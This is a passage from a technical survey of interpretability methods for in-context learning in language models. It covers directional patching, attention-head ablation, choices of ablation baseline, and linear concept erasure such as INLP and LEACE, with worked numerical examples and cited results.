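The cancellation in the toy network is a special case of a more general result. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's states, and let $w$ be the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the state. For perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ of length one that together span the space,

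$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta)$$

The left side is the effect of the whole state, and each term on the right is the effect of one direction. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the others must together have a negative effect.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along $\Delta$. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The extra effect of the halfway direction comes from moving the state along the second coordinate, where the two runs don't differ, so it doesn't show that this direction better represents what changed. Patching the perpendicular direction as well would undo that movement.

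Training for a larger effect selects directions of this kind. If all pairs of runs share one output gradient, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change in the state, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the decoder on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, patching the best single direction has about 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole state.

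One study compared patching learned directions with patching the whole state on 90 tasks and 14 models, which ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. It measured the effect of a patch as the change in the log-odds of the donor's answer over the recipient's. Just before the decoder, directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) with its usual cross-entropy objective had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the DAS effect to the whole-state effect was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. When DAS was instead trained to match the whole-state effect, the median difference from that effect was 3%, so the excess came mostly from the training objective.

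Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested every second layer of six small models and the state just before the decoder. Patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of model, task, layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of them, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

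Attention accounts for much of the excess. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing "I cherished it". Patching the whole state at the verb after layer 10 had about 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the DAS direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values in the unpatched run, the effect of the DAS direction also fell to 9%. Patching that direction had made the last token attend more to the verb, which patching the whole state didn't do.

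They recommend checking any learned direction against whole-state patching:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger figure.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to this figure, and don't count any excess as additional evidence about the place.
3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

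They also suggest repeating the patch with attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

The check compares effect sizes, so passing it can't confirm that a direction is genuine. In the toy network, the diagonal direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence that the model uses it. The feed-forward direction clearly fails, since patching the whole component had the opposite effect.

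Tanyel and Ayvaz tested no few-shot tasks. Their tasks cover grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and similar contrasts between two inputs. The first-order result also applies to few-shot prompts, but the size of the excess there is unknown. Tang and colleagues' subspace shows no excess in accuracy, since it scored 60.5% compared with 65.5% for the whole state. However, an excess may not show up in accuracy when the whole-state patch already gets nearly every possible answer right, as it did here, so comparing log-odds would be more informative.

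The whole state is also a poor reference when the donor has a different query. At a late layer, copying the whole state from a "Brazil →" run should produce "Brasília", which counts as a failure if the right answer is "Nairobi". A subspace that transferred only the task should then have more effect on "Nairobi" than the whole state, because the rest of the state would promote "Brasília". Tanyel and Ayvaz note a similar problem in benchmarks that require a patch to change one attribute of a city and preserve the others, where whole-state patching fails because it changes them all. For few-shot tasks, an average over many donor queries would be a fairer reference.

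## Ablating attention heads

Ablating attention heads tests whether few-shot accuracy depends on them. The experimenter gives the model an ordinary few-shot prompt, switches off the heads whose outputs make up the function vector, and measures how far accuracy falls.

Ablating a fifth of a model's heads will usually reduce its few-shot accuracy whatever those heads do, so the drop is usually compared with the drop from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. If few-shot accuracy depends specifically on the function-vector heads, ablating them should reduce it much more than ablating random heads does.

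### Function-vector heads compared with random heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran this test on 12 models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion), and Llama 2 (7 billion).

They scored every head on 26 tasks with Todd and colleagues' patching method. They then ablated heads on 19 other tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt. Eleven of the 19 tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection, four were variations on it, and the other four required the model to track which items in a text belonged together. Some heads score highly by luck or because they help with one particular task. If the same tasks were used for scoring and ablation, these heads would look more necessary than they are.

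In each model, they ablated the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task dataset. In Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads, that is about 10 to 200 heads.

Ablating function-vector heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy across the models. In Pythia 6.9B, average accuracy fell from about 50% to about 20% as the number of ablated heads grew. That average includes four tasks, out of 19, on which the model scored below 30% with nothing ablated, such as capitalising the second letter of a word, which left little room for ablation to reduce accuracy on them.

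### Induction heads

Earlier research had credited few-shot learning to a different kind of head, the induction head. An induction head locates an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and copies that token into its prediction. If a story has already mentioned "Lena Ortiz", an induction head at the next "Lena" makes "Ortiz" more likely.

Yin and Steinhardt measured this behaviour on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. Let $A_k$ be the share of its attention that a head, on reaching the second copy of token number $k$, gives to the token that came after the first copy. The head's induction score is the average of these shares:

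$$S_I = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \cdots + A_{50}}{50}$$

Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help to predict the second half, but copying does.

In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →", an induction head at the last arrow should attend to "Paris" and "Tokyo", the tokens that follow the earlier arrows. Copying either would give a capital city, but the wrong one. Function-vector heads also attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, so it isn't surprising that heads' induction and function-vector scores correlate. In most of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and vice versa.

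However, few heads were at the very top of both rankings. Seven of the 12 models had no head in the top 2% of both, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. This is weak evidence for the smallest models, since 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is a single head.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that developed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

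### Ablating one kind and sparing the other

Because of this correlation, ablating the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. Performance fell by up to about 32% on abstract patterns, and on language tasks the models lost most of the benefit of the demonstrations. In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, removing induction heads also hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, although less than removing function-vector heads. As more heads were ablated, the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads converged, but the two sets of heads also overlapped more.

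They therefore repeated the test with overlapping heads excluded. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next one in the ranking. When ablating function-vector heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score in the same way.

In models with more than a billion parameters, this made ablating induction heads only about as harmful as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The difference between induction and function-vector heads grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model ablating either kind had similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the damage in the earlier experiments came from heads that scored highly on both measures.

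This comparison favors the function-vector score, which already measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. Heads that affect few-shot answers on 26 tasks are likely to affect them on 19 others too. Exclusion also removes from the induction group the heads with the largest known effect on few-shot answers, even if they have that effect through induction. The experiment does show that a strong induction pattern isn't enough to make a head important, and that heads without one can matter a lot. It doesn't show how much induction contributes in heads that score high on both measures.

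Some later results also look very different. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports these average accuracies on text classification:

| Model | No ablation | Random heads ablated | Induction heads ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1% | 77.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.8% | 73.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 66.2% | 36.5% | 1.2% |

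An accuracy of 1% is far lower than guessing among the labels would give, so the models had evidently stopped answering with the labels. This fits a finding in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% of the heads that help the model recognise the possible labels, but only to the top 50% of those that help it choose the right one. Induction heads may therefore matter most on tasks where the demonstrations have to supply the answer words. Overlap with function-vector heads could also explain part of the drop.

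### Loss at early and late tokens

Much of the earlier case for induction heads rested on a different measure. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. With the sign that Yin and Steinhardt use, the token-loss difference is

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, so a larger $\Delta$ means that the model gains more from the extra context.

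Yin and Steinhardt computed this difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function-vector heads did, the reverse of the few-shot result. They attribute their disagreement with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure, and less to the overlap between the two types of head or the use of small models.

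The two measures differ because an induction head can copy names and phrases that recur in ordinary text, but it can't copy the answer "Nairobi" in a few-shot prompt about capitals. That word doesn't appear anywhere in the prompt.

The subtraction in the token-loss difference also hides some of the damage. Kapl, Maile and colleagues ran similar ablations on three models with up to three billion parameters: an ordinary transformer and two models built by copying or reusing layers (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, 2026). In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. They then ablated 9% of the heads and measured the increase in loss at each token position. With function-vector heads, the increase mostly levelled off after the early tokens, so subtracting one loss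 from the other cancels much of it. With induction heads, it kept growing. In the ordinary transformer, ablating function-vector heads did more harm than ablating induction heads even at late positions, although the token-loss difference gives the opposite ranking.

Ablating a head can make a model's predictions worse but improve a score that measures how much the loss falls between an early and a later token. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.5 at token 500, a difference of 0.5. If an ablation raises these losses to 3.6 and 2.9, the difference grows to 0.7. Olsson and colleagues observed such increases after ablating most heads other than induction heads. They suggest that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, and that the context helps more when general prediction gets worse.

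### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The replacement value determines what an ablation deletes. Suppose a head writes three numbers at the last token: a constant 10, a task value that is 2 for naming capitals and −2 for translating into French, and a query value that averages zero. For "Kenya →" after demonstrations of naming capitals, it writes (10, 2, 1). The reference prompts are split evenly between the two tasks.

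| Replacement | Value written | Task information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (10, 2, 1) | Intact |
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | Gone, and so is the constant |
| Mean over both tasks | (10, 0, 0) | Gone |
| Mean over capitals prompts only | (10, 2, 0) | Intact |
| Resampled from a French prompt | (10, −2, −1) | Replaced by the wrong task |

Zero ablation also removes the constant part of a head's output, which later layers receive in every ordinary run. Its absence may disrupt those layers and lower accuracy even if the model does not use the task value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero typically lies outside a network's normal range of activations.

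Mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve what those prompts share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. Averaging only over prompts for the capitals task would therefore leave the task vector in place, and we would learn nothing from finding no drop in accuracy. Kapl and colleagues avoided this by averaging over 29 tasks. Such an average still preserves anything common to all few-shot prompts, perhaps a signal to give a short answer, so the test can't show whether the model needs that signal.

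An average output can also be abnormal. In the example, the task value is always 2 or −2 in ordinary runs, so the average of 0 never occurs. Resampling uses an output that did occur, and *The Hydra Effect* describes it as probably the most principled option for that reason. But in few-shot tasks, the replacement can carry instructions for another task. Accuracy might then fall because the wrong task interferes, even if the model could have done the original task without the head.

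Averages can also fail when they include too few prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each token position, and points out that at the last position of the longest prompt, the average comes from that prompt alone, so ablating there changes nothing.

How much the replacement value matters depends on the experiment. Yin and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they replaced outputs with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for maths word problems, and performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when the experiment removed a set of important components. But when it kept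 only those components and replaced everything else, the model preserved 33% of its predictions with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampling. Replacement values probably matter more as the ablated part of the model grows, which is a reason for caution about results from ablating 20% of heads.

The choice of replacement value can also reverse the direction of an effect. In Wang's experiments on Pythia models, zeroing the outputs of the heads that support the right answer lowered accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family. Replacing those outputs with their task averages lowered accuracy on one family and raised it on the other.

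### Small drops and unlucky baselines

A model may depend on heads in a group even if ablating the whole group has little effect. Wang ablated supporting and suppressing heads separately and then together. In the smallest Pythia model on one rule family, zeroing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25, and zeroing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29 and increased accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. Zeroing both groups left the log-odds almost unchanged, so an experimenter who ablated only the combined group might have concluded that none of these heads mattered. Other heads can also compensate for the ablated ones, which would make the measured drop smaller.

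The random baseline can also mislead. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which ablating one selected head cut a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths word problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. Ablating two of three randomly chosen early heads changed accuracy by less than two points, but ablating the third lowered it by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from such a small sample, and recommends comparing a head with 10 to 20 random heads from the same range of layers. Averaging over many heads at once reduces the influence of extreme draws, but the 27-point drop from random ablation in Llama 2 7B suggests that it doesn't eliminate the problem.

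### What else a head's output contains

If an experiment avoids all these problems, and accuracy falls much further without the function-vector heads than without random ones, then accuracy depends on something those heads write. But ablation replaces each head's entire output, which has 128 dimensions in Pythia 6.9B. The function vector, an average over many prompts, is only one part of what the heads write on any given prompt.

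*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares function-vector heads with concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. Ablating either kind produced the same drop in translation accuracy. Patching function-vector heads from one prompt into another changed the output language, while patching concept induction heads changed which word the model translated. A correct translation requires both the right language and the right meaning, so the ablation results alone couldn't distinguish a head that carries the task from one that carries the content.

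*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) combines injection with ablation on a task of continuing abstract patterns such as ABB, in which the second item repeats. In prompts without demonstrations, injecting a function vector into Gemma 2 2B gave 86.0% accuracy on one pattern and 88.5% on another. Also zeroing a group of retrieval heads at the last token reduced accuracy to 13.0% and 28.5%. The function vector was still present, so these heads probably do later work that the task requires, such as fetching the item that the pattern calls for.

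Ablating the same retrieval heads in an ordinary few-shot run would presumably lower accuracy too, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model needs a task vector. Testing the vector itself requires removing only its direction from each head's output and leaving the rest in place.

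## Removing task directions: projection and concept erasure

Directional ablation, $h \leftarrow h - v(v \cdot h)$, deletes only the component of $h$ along a chosen unit vector $v$, whereas ablating a head deletes its entire output. Here $h$ can be either the residual stream or the output of a single head.

Several tasks usually need several directions. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the task subspace, the subspace version is

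$$h \leftarrow h - VV^\top h$$

Extracted task vectors are rarely perpendicular to one another, so the experimenter has to convert them into an orthonormal basis before projecting them out. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ span the whole plane, so removing their span from $(3, 4)$ should leave $(0, 0)$. But subtracting the projections of $(3, 4)$ onto the two original vectors gives $(3,4) - (3,0) - (3,4) = (-3, 0)$.

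A raw function vector includes whatever all few-shot prompts have in common, so projecting it out also deletes some of that shared information. Subtracting the average over tasks from each task's vector leaves only what distinguishes the tasks. For a similar reason, it is often better to set the projected component to its average value than to zero, using $h \leftarrow h - VV^\top(h - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average activation.

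Even a well-chosen direction may not be the only one that encodes the task. Concept erasure therefore starts from the task labels instead of a chosen direction, and removes whatever a linear classifier could use to predict those labels.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
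2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on its output.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

With two labels, the classifier has a single weight vector, so each round is one directional ablation.

A small example shows why one round usually isn't enough. Suppose half the activations come from naming capitals and half from translating into French. The task means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the covariance of all the activations together is

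$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two task means differ only in the first coordinate, but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, -0.6)$. Although the second coordinate doesn't reveal the task by itself, it correlates with the first, so the classifier uses it to cancel some of the noise in the first coordinate.

Projecting out $(1, -0.6)$ moves the means to about $(0.26, 0.44)$ and $(-0.26, -0.44)$, so they still differ. If the activations in each task are normally distributed with the same spread, the best classifier's accuracy falls from 89% to 66%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. A second round of INLP removes the only remaining direction, which sets every activation to $(0, 0)$ and erases all other information along with the task.

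Real activations have far more dimensions to spare, but erasing a concept can take many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds on word vectors to hide whether a word leaned male or female. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network could still recover the label 85.0% of the time.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds of INLP with mean projection, which projects out the difference between the two class means in a single step. Mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less. In the example above, it projects out $(1, 0)$, which moves both task means to $(0, 0)$.

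### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) explains why mean projection works. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Making the class means equal is therefore enough to erase a label linearly. The result holds for all convex losses, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

Many transformations do this. The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance:

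$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{xz}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between the activations and the labels. $W = (\Sigma_{xx}^{1/2})^{+}$ whitens the activations, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and no two correlate. The plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with the labels after whitening. The formula subtracts the mean from $x$, whitens the result, keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, undoes the whitening, and subtracts this part from the original $x$.

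With two tasks whose means differ by $\delta$, and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[x])}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

In the example, $\delta = (2, 0)$ and the overall mean is zero. For the activation $(3, 4)$, the fraction is $(3 - 0.6 \times 4)/2 = 0.3$, so LEACE subtracts $0.3 \times (2, 0) = (0.6, 0)$ and leaves $(2.4, 4)$. The fraction is 0.5 at the task mean $(1, 0)$ and −0.5 at the other task mean, $(-1, 0)$, so LEACE moves both means to $(0, 0)$.

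| Method | Task means after erasure | $(3, 4)$ becomes | Average squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain projection along $(1, 0)$ | both $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 4)$ | 2 |
| INLP, two rounds | both $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 3 |
| LEACE | both $(0, 0)$ | $(2.4, 4)$ | 1.64 |

The second coordinate predicts a value of 2.4 for the first ($0.6 \times 4$). This predictable part has the same average in both tasks, so LEACE keeps it, while plain projection deletes it.

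The difference between LEACE and plain projection could affect a causal experiment. Suppose a later layer computes a task score with the weights $(1, -0.6)$, where positive scores favour capitals and negative scores favour French. The original activation scores $3 - 2.4 = 0.6$, which slightly favours capitals. After LEACE, every activation scores 0. After plain projection, this activation scores $-2.4$, which strongly favours French. Such errors average out over many activations, which is why the task is linearly unreadable, but they may change the layer's output on a single prompt. Accuracy could then fall both because the projection removed task information and because it introduced a false task signal.

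LEACE also removes few directions, because the means of $k$ tasks can differ along at most $k - 1$. Erasing the identity of 12 tasks therefore removes at most 11 directions, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that erasing a label with two values removes at most one.

Linear erasure still leaves ways to read the task. Two tasks can have the same mean but different spreads, which a non-linear layer could detect. The label may also be readable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unreadable across a set of biographies but readable among the nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group. In few-shot prompts, one coordinate might be +1 for capitalising and −1 for repeating a word when the query is a country, and the reverse when it is a common noun. The overall means would be equal,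 so LEACE would not change the coordinate, and any layer that had access to the query type could still read the task from it.

### Erasure as a test of use

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned erasure into a test of whether a model uses a property. If the model relies on a word's part of speech to predict words, erasing part of speech should make its predictions worse. The researchers ran INLP on the final representations of BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides, and compared the effect on its predictions with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

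| Property erased | Directions removed | Classifier accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
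| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time (guessing gives 59%), but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Performance evidently didn't depend on the information at that layer, though earlier layers may have used it. Across the six properties, classifier accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt performance.

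The random-direction control matters most in the first row. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 destroys nearly all the information in them. After subtracting the drop caused by removing random directions, only about five of the 87 points lost are specific to grammatical dependencies. The evidence that BERT uses coarse part of speech is much stronger, since erasing it caused a 32-point drop and removing random directions caused a drop of about four.

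Elazar and colleagues also tested whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and fine-tuned its output layer. This restored accuracy for most properties, but accuracy for dependencies reached only 74%, so INLP had deleted other useful information there. The test can understate the damage because fine-tuning can repair some of it.

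Later work found that INLP could remove too much and still leave some of the target information behind. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance after INLP. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Anyone using INLP alone would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech.

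*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so those cases gave no evidence that the model uses the property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. The models also recovered more of their performance after these methods than after INLP when they got the correct labels back.

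An erasure method can damage other information even if it removes fewer directions. *LEACE* erased part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. It compared its method with spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal projection that removes the same number of directions and also prevents any linear classifier from recovering the label. The loss was 0.69 both for the intact model and after removing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal. For comparison, a predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.90. Since both methods erased the same label, much of the extra loss with the orthogonal projection must come from damage to other information. Some of the increase with LEACE may come from such damage too.

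*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring interventions on both problems. Completeness, $C$, measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, $S$, measures how well it preserves the others. The overall reliability is their harmonic mean:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An eraser with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but scores zero.

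### Familiar and novel tasks in small transformers

The properties in these experiments were grammatical. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, removed task representations themselves, in small transformers that they trained from scratch on three kinds of synthetic sequence:

- Rolls of a biased die, where each task is a different set of probabilities for the six faces.
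- Markov chains with six states, where each task is a different table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next.
- Linear regression, where each task is a different set of weights and the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs.

The model never sees a label for the task, so it has to infer the task from the sequence so far. Three familiar tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a large pool of rare tasks shared the other 10%. When there were only a few rare tasks, the models could memorise them all, but with about a thousand, they learned a general method that also worked on new tasks Yan and colleagues drew for testing.

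To get task vectors, they averaged the residual stream for each familiar task late in the sequence and subtracted the overall average. The three resulting vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane. Yan and colleagues then removed this plane, using a scaling factor $\gamma$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \gamma P h$$

They also searched for a second subspace, of two to six dimensions, whose removal would do the most damage on the rare tasks. The search excluded the task plane and most of the directions that encode the current token. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size, also perpendicular to the task plane. These are the increases in loss, averaged over a band of middle layers:

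| Sequences | Task plane removed: familiar / novel tasks | Second subspace removed: familiar / novel tasks | Random subspace removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% | 3% |
| Markov chains | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% | 3% |
| Linear regression | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% | 2% |

The percentages give the increase in loss relative to the in-context gain, which is the amount by which the sequence so far reduces the model's loss. If the loss is 1.8 without context and 1.3 with it, the gain is 0.5. An intervention that made the context useless would return the loss to 1.8, an increase of 100%. An increase of 211% would raise the loss to about 2.36, so the model would predict worse than it does without context.

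The scaling factor $\gamma$ may partly explain why some figures exceed the roughly 100% degradation that might be expected from deleting the task information. It was 1.5 for dice, 2 for regression and 2.5 for Markov chains. Only $\gamma = 1$ is ordinary removal. With $\gamma = 2$ the component keeps its size but points the other way, and with $\gamma = 2.5$ it also becomes 1.5 times as long.

Because the three task vectors add up to zero, reversing one of them points the state towards the other two. If the state's component in the plane is exactly $\theta_1$, a factor of 1.5 changes it to

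$$-0.5\,\theta_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 + \theta_3)$$

That is the point halfway between the two wrong tasks, ignoring anything that the overall average and the current token contribute in the plane. The model behaves as if it had ruled out the right task, rather than as if it had lost track of the task. The experiment is therefore partly a steering test, and it doesn't show how much damage plain deletion would do. In the regression model, even reversing the component removed less than the full gain, so deleting it would presumably remove less still.

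Yan and colleagues also used a scaling factor of 2 or 2.5 for the second subspace, but they did the same for the random subspaces, so that comparison is fair. Some of the result follows from the search, since they chose directions that harm the rare tasks, and the model handles novel tasks in the same way. But the search used no data from the familiar tasks, and its only safeguard for performance on them was excluding the task plane. Losses of only 2–4% on the familiar tasks are therefore good evidence that the model handles them separately from the rare and novel ones.

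The search required the second subspace to be perpendicular to the task plane, so the experiment above can't show that the model itself arranges them that way. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the search in the Markov-chain model without this requirement. From the third layer on, the directions that mattered most for novel tasks overlapped with the task plane no more than random directions would. Early in training the overlap was five to nine times the chance level, so the model learns this separation.

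In the middle and later layers, the second subspace seems to hold running statistics of the current sequence. For dice, the frequency of each face so far, together with the current token and position, explained 83–94% of the variation in this subspace. A model that tracks these frequencies can handle a die it wasn't trained on, whereas the task plane only helps it recognise one of the three dice it was trained on.

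The contrast persisted when Yan and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and repeated the dice and Markov-chain experiments with three new random seeds. Removing the task plane reduced performance on familiar tasks by 177% and 130% of the gain. The contrast disappears in the last layers, where removing either subspace can harm performance on both kinds of task. The exact effect sizes are less certain. In the layer-by-layer results for regression, the drop on novel tasks is roughly 130–175% of the gain in the same layers for which the average is 85%, although both sets of figures show the same contrast.

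A separate steering test supports the claim that the model uses the plane to identify its task. In models trained on three tasks, Yan and colleagues replaced the state's component in the plane with a random mixture of the three task vectors, such as 50% of the first, 30% of the second and 20% of the third, and left the rest unchanged. They then compared the model's predictions with the ideal predictions for that mixture. The average divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

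Several comparisons make this more convincing. In the Markov-chain model, random vectors of the same length left the divergence at 0.22. Vectors in the correct plane but with the tasks swapped or relabelled gave 0.14–0.20, so each position in the plane has a specific meaning. The ideal predictions for the most heavily weighted task alone diverged from the target by 0.09, more than the steered model did, which suggests that the model blends tasks.

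### Erasing the task in a pretrained model

Yan and colleagues also looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as antonyms and English to French, and paired each with an unnatural variant, such as writing the query twice ("run" → "runrun"). In 11 of the models, the task vectors for the ordinary tasks accounted for 51–67% of the variation in states from ordinary prompts, but at most 12% of the variation in states from variant prompts. In Gemma-3-4B, the figure for variant prompts was 41%.

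This is weaker evidence than the synthetic results. The subspace included no task vectors from the variants, so a familiar task left out of it might have looked just as distant. The measurements are also observational, and Yan and colleagues say that causal validation in pretrained models has yet to be done.

The most direct test would erase task identity from a pretrained model's few-shot runs and measure the loss in accuracy. None of the erasure experiments described above does this. The closest is probably Tigges and colleagues' removal of a sentiment direction, but their prompts had no demonstrations. The experiment could go as follows:

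1. Choose a dozen tasks that accept the same queries, such as giving an English word's French translation, its antonym or its first letter. If some tasks used countries and others used verbs, erasing the task would also erase the type of query.
2. Run many few-shot prompts for each task, record the last token's state at a middle layer, and fit LEACE to the task labels. A few hundred prompts would be too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 dimensions. *LEACE* used about four million tokens to fit its language-model erasers.
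3. Apply the fitted transformation to few-shot runs with new queries and demonstrations, and train fresh classifiers on the results, both linear and non-linear, to check that the task is gone.
4. Measure accuracy, and express the loss as a share of the gap between few-shot accuracy and accuracy without demonstrations.
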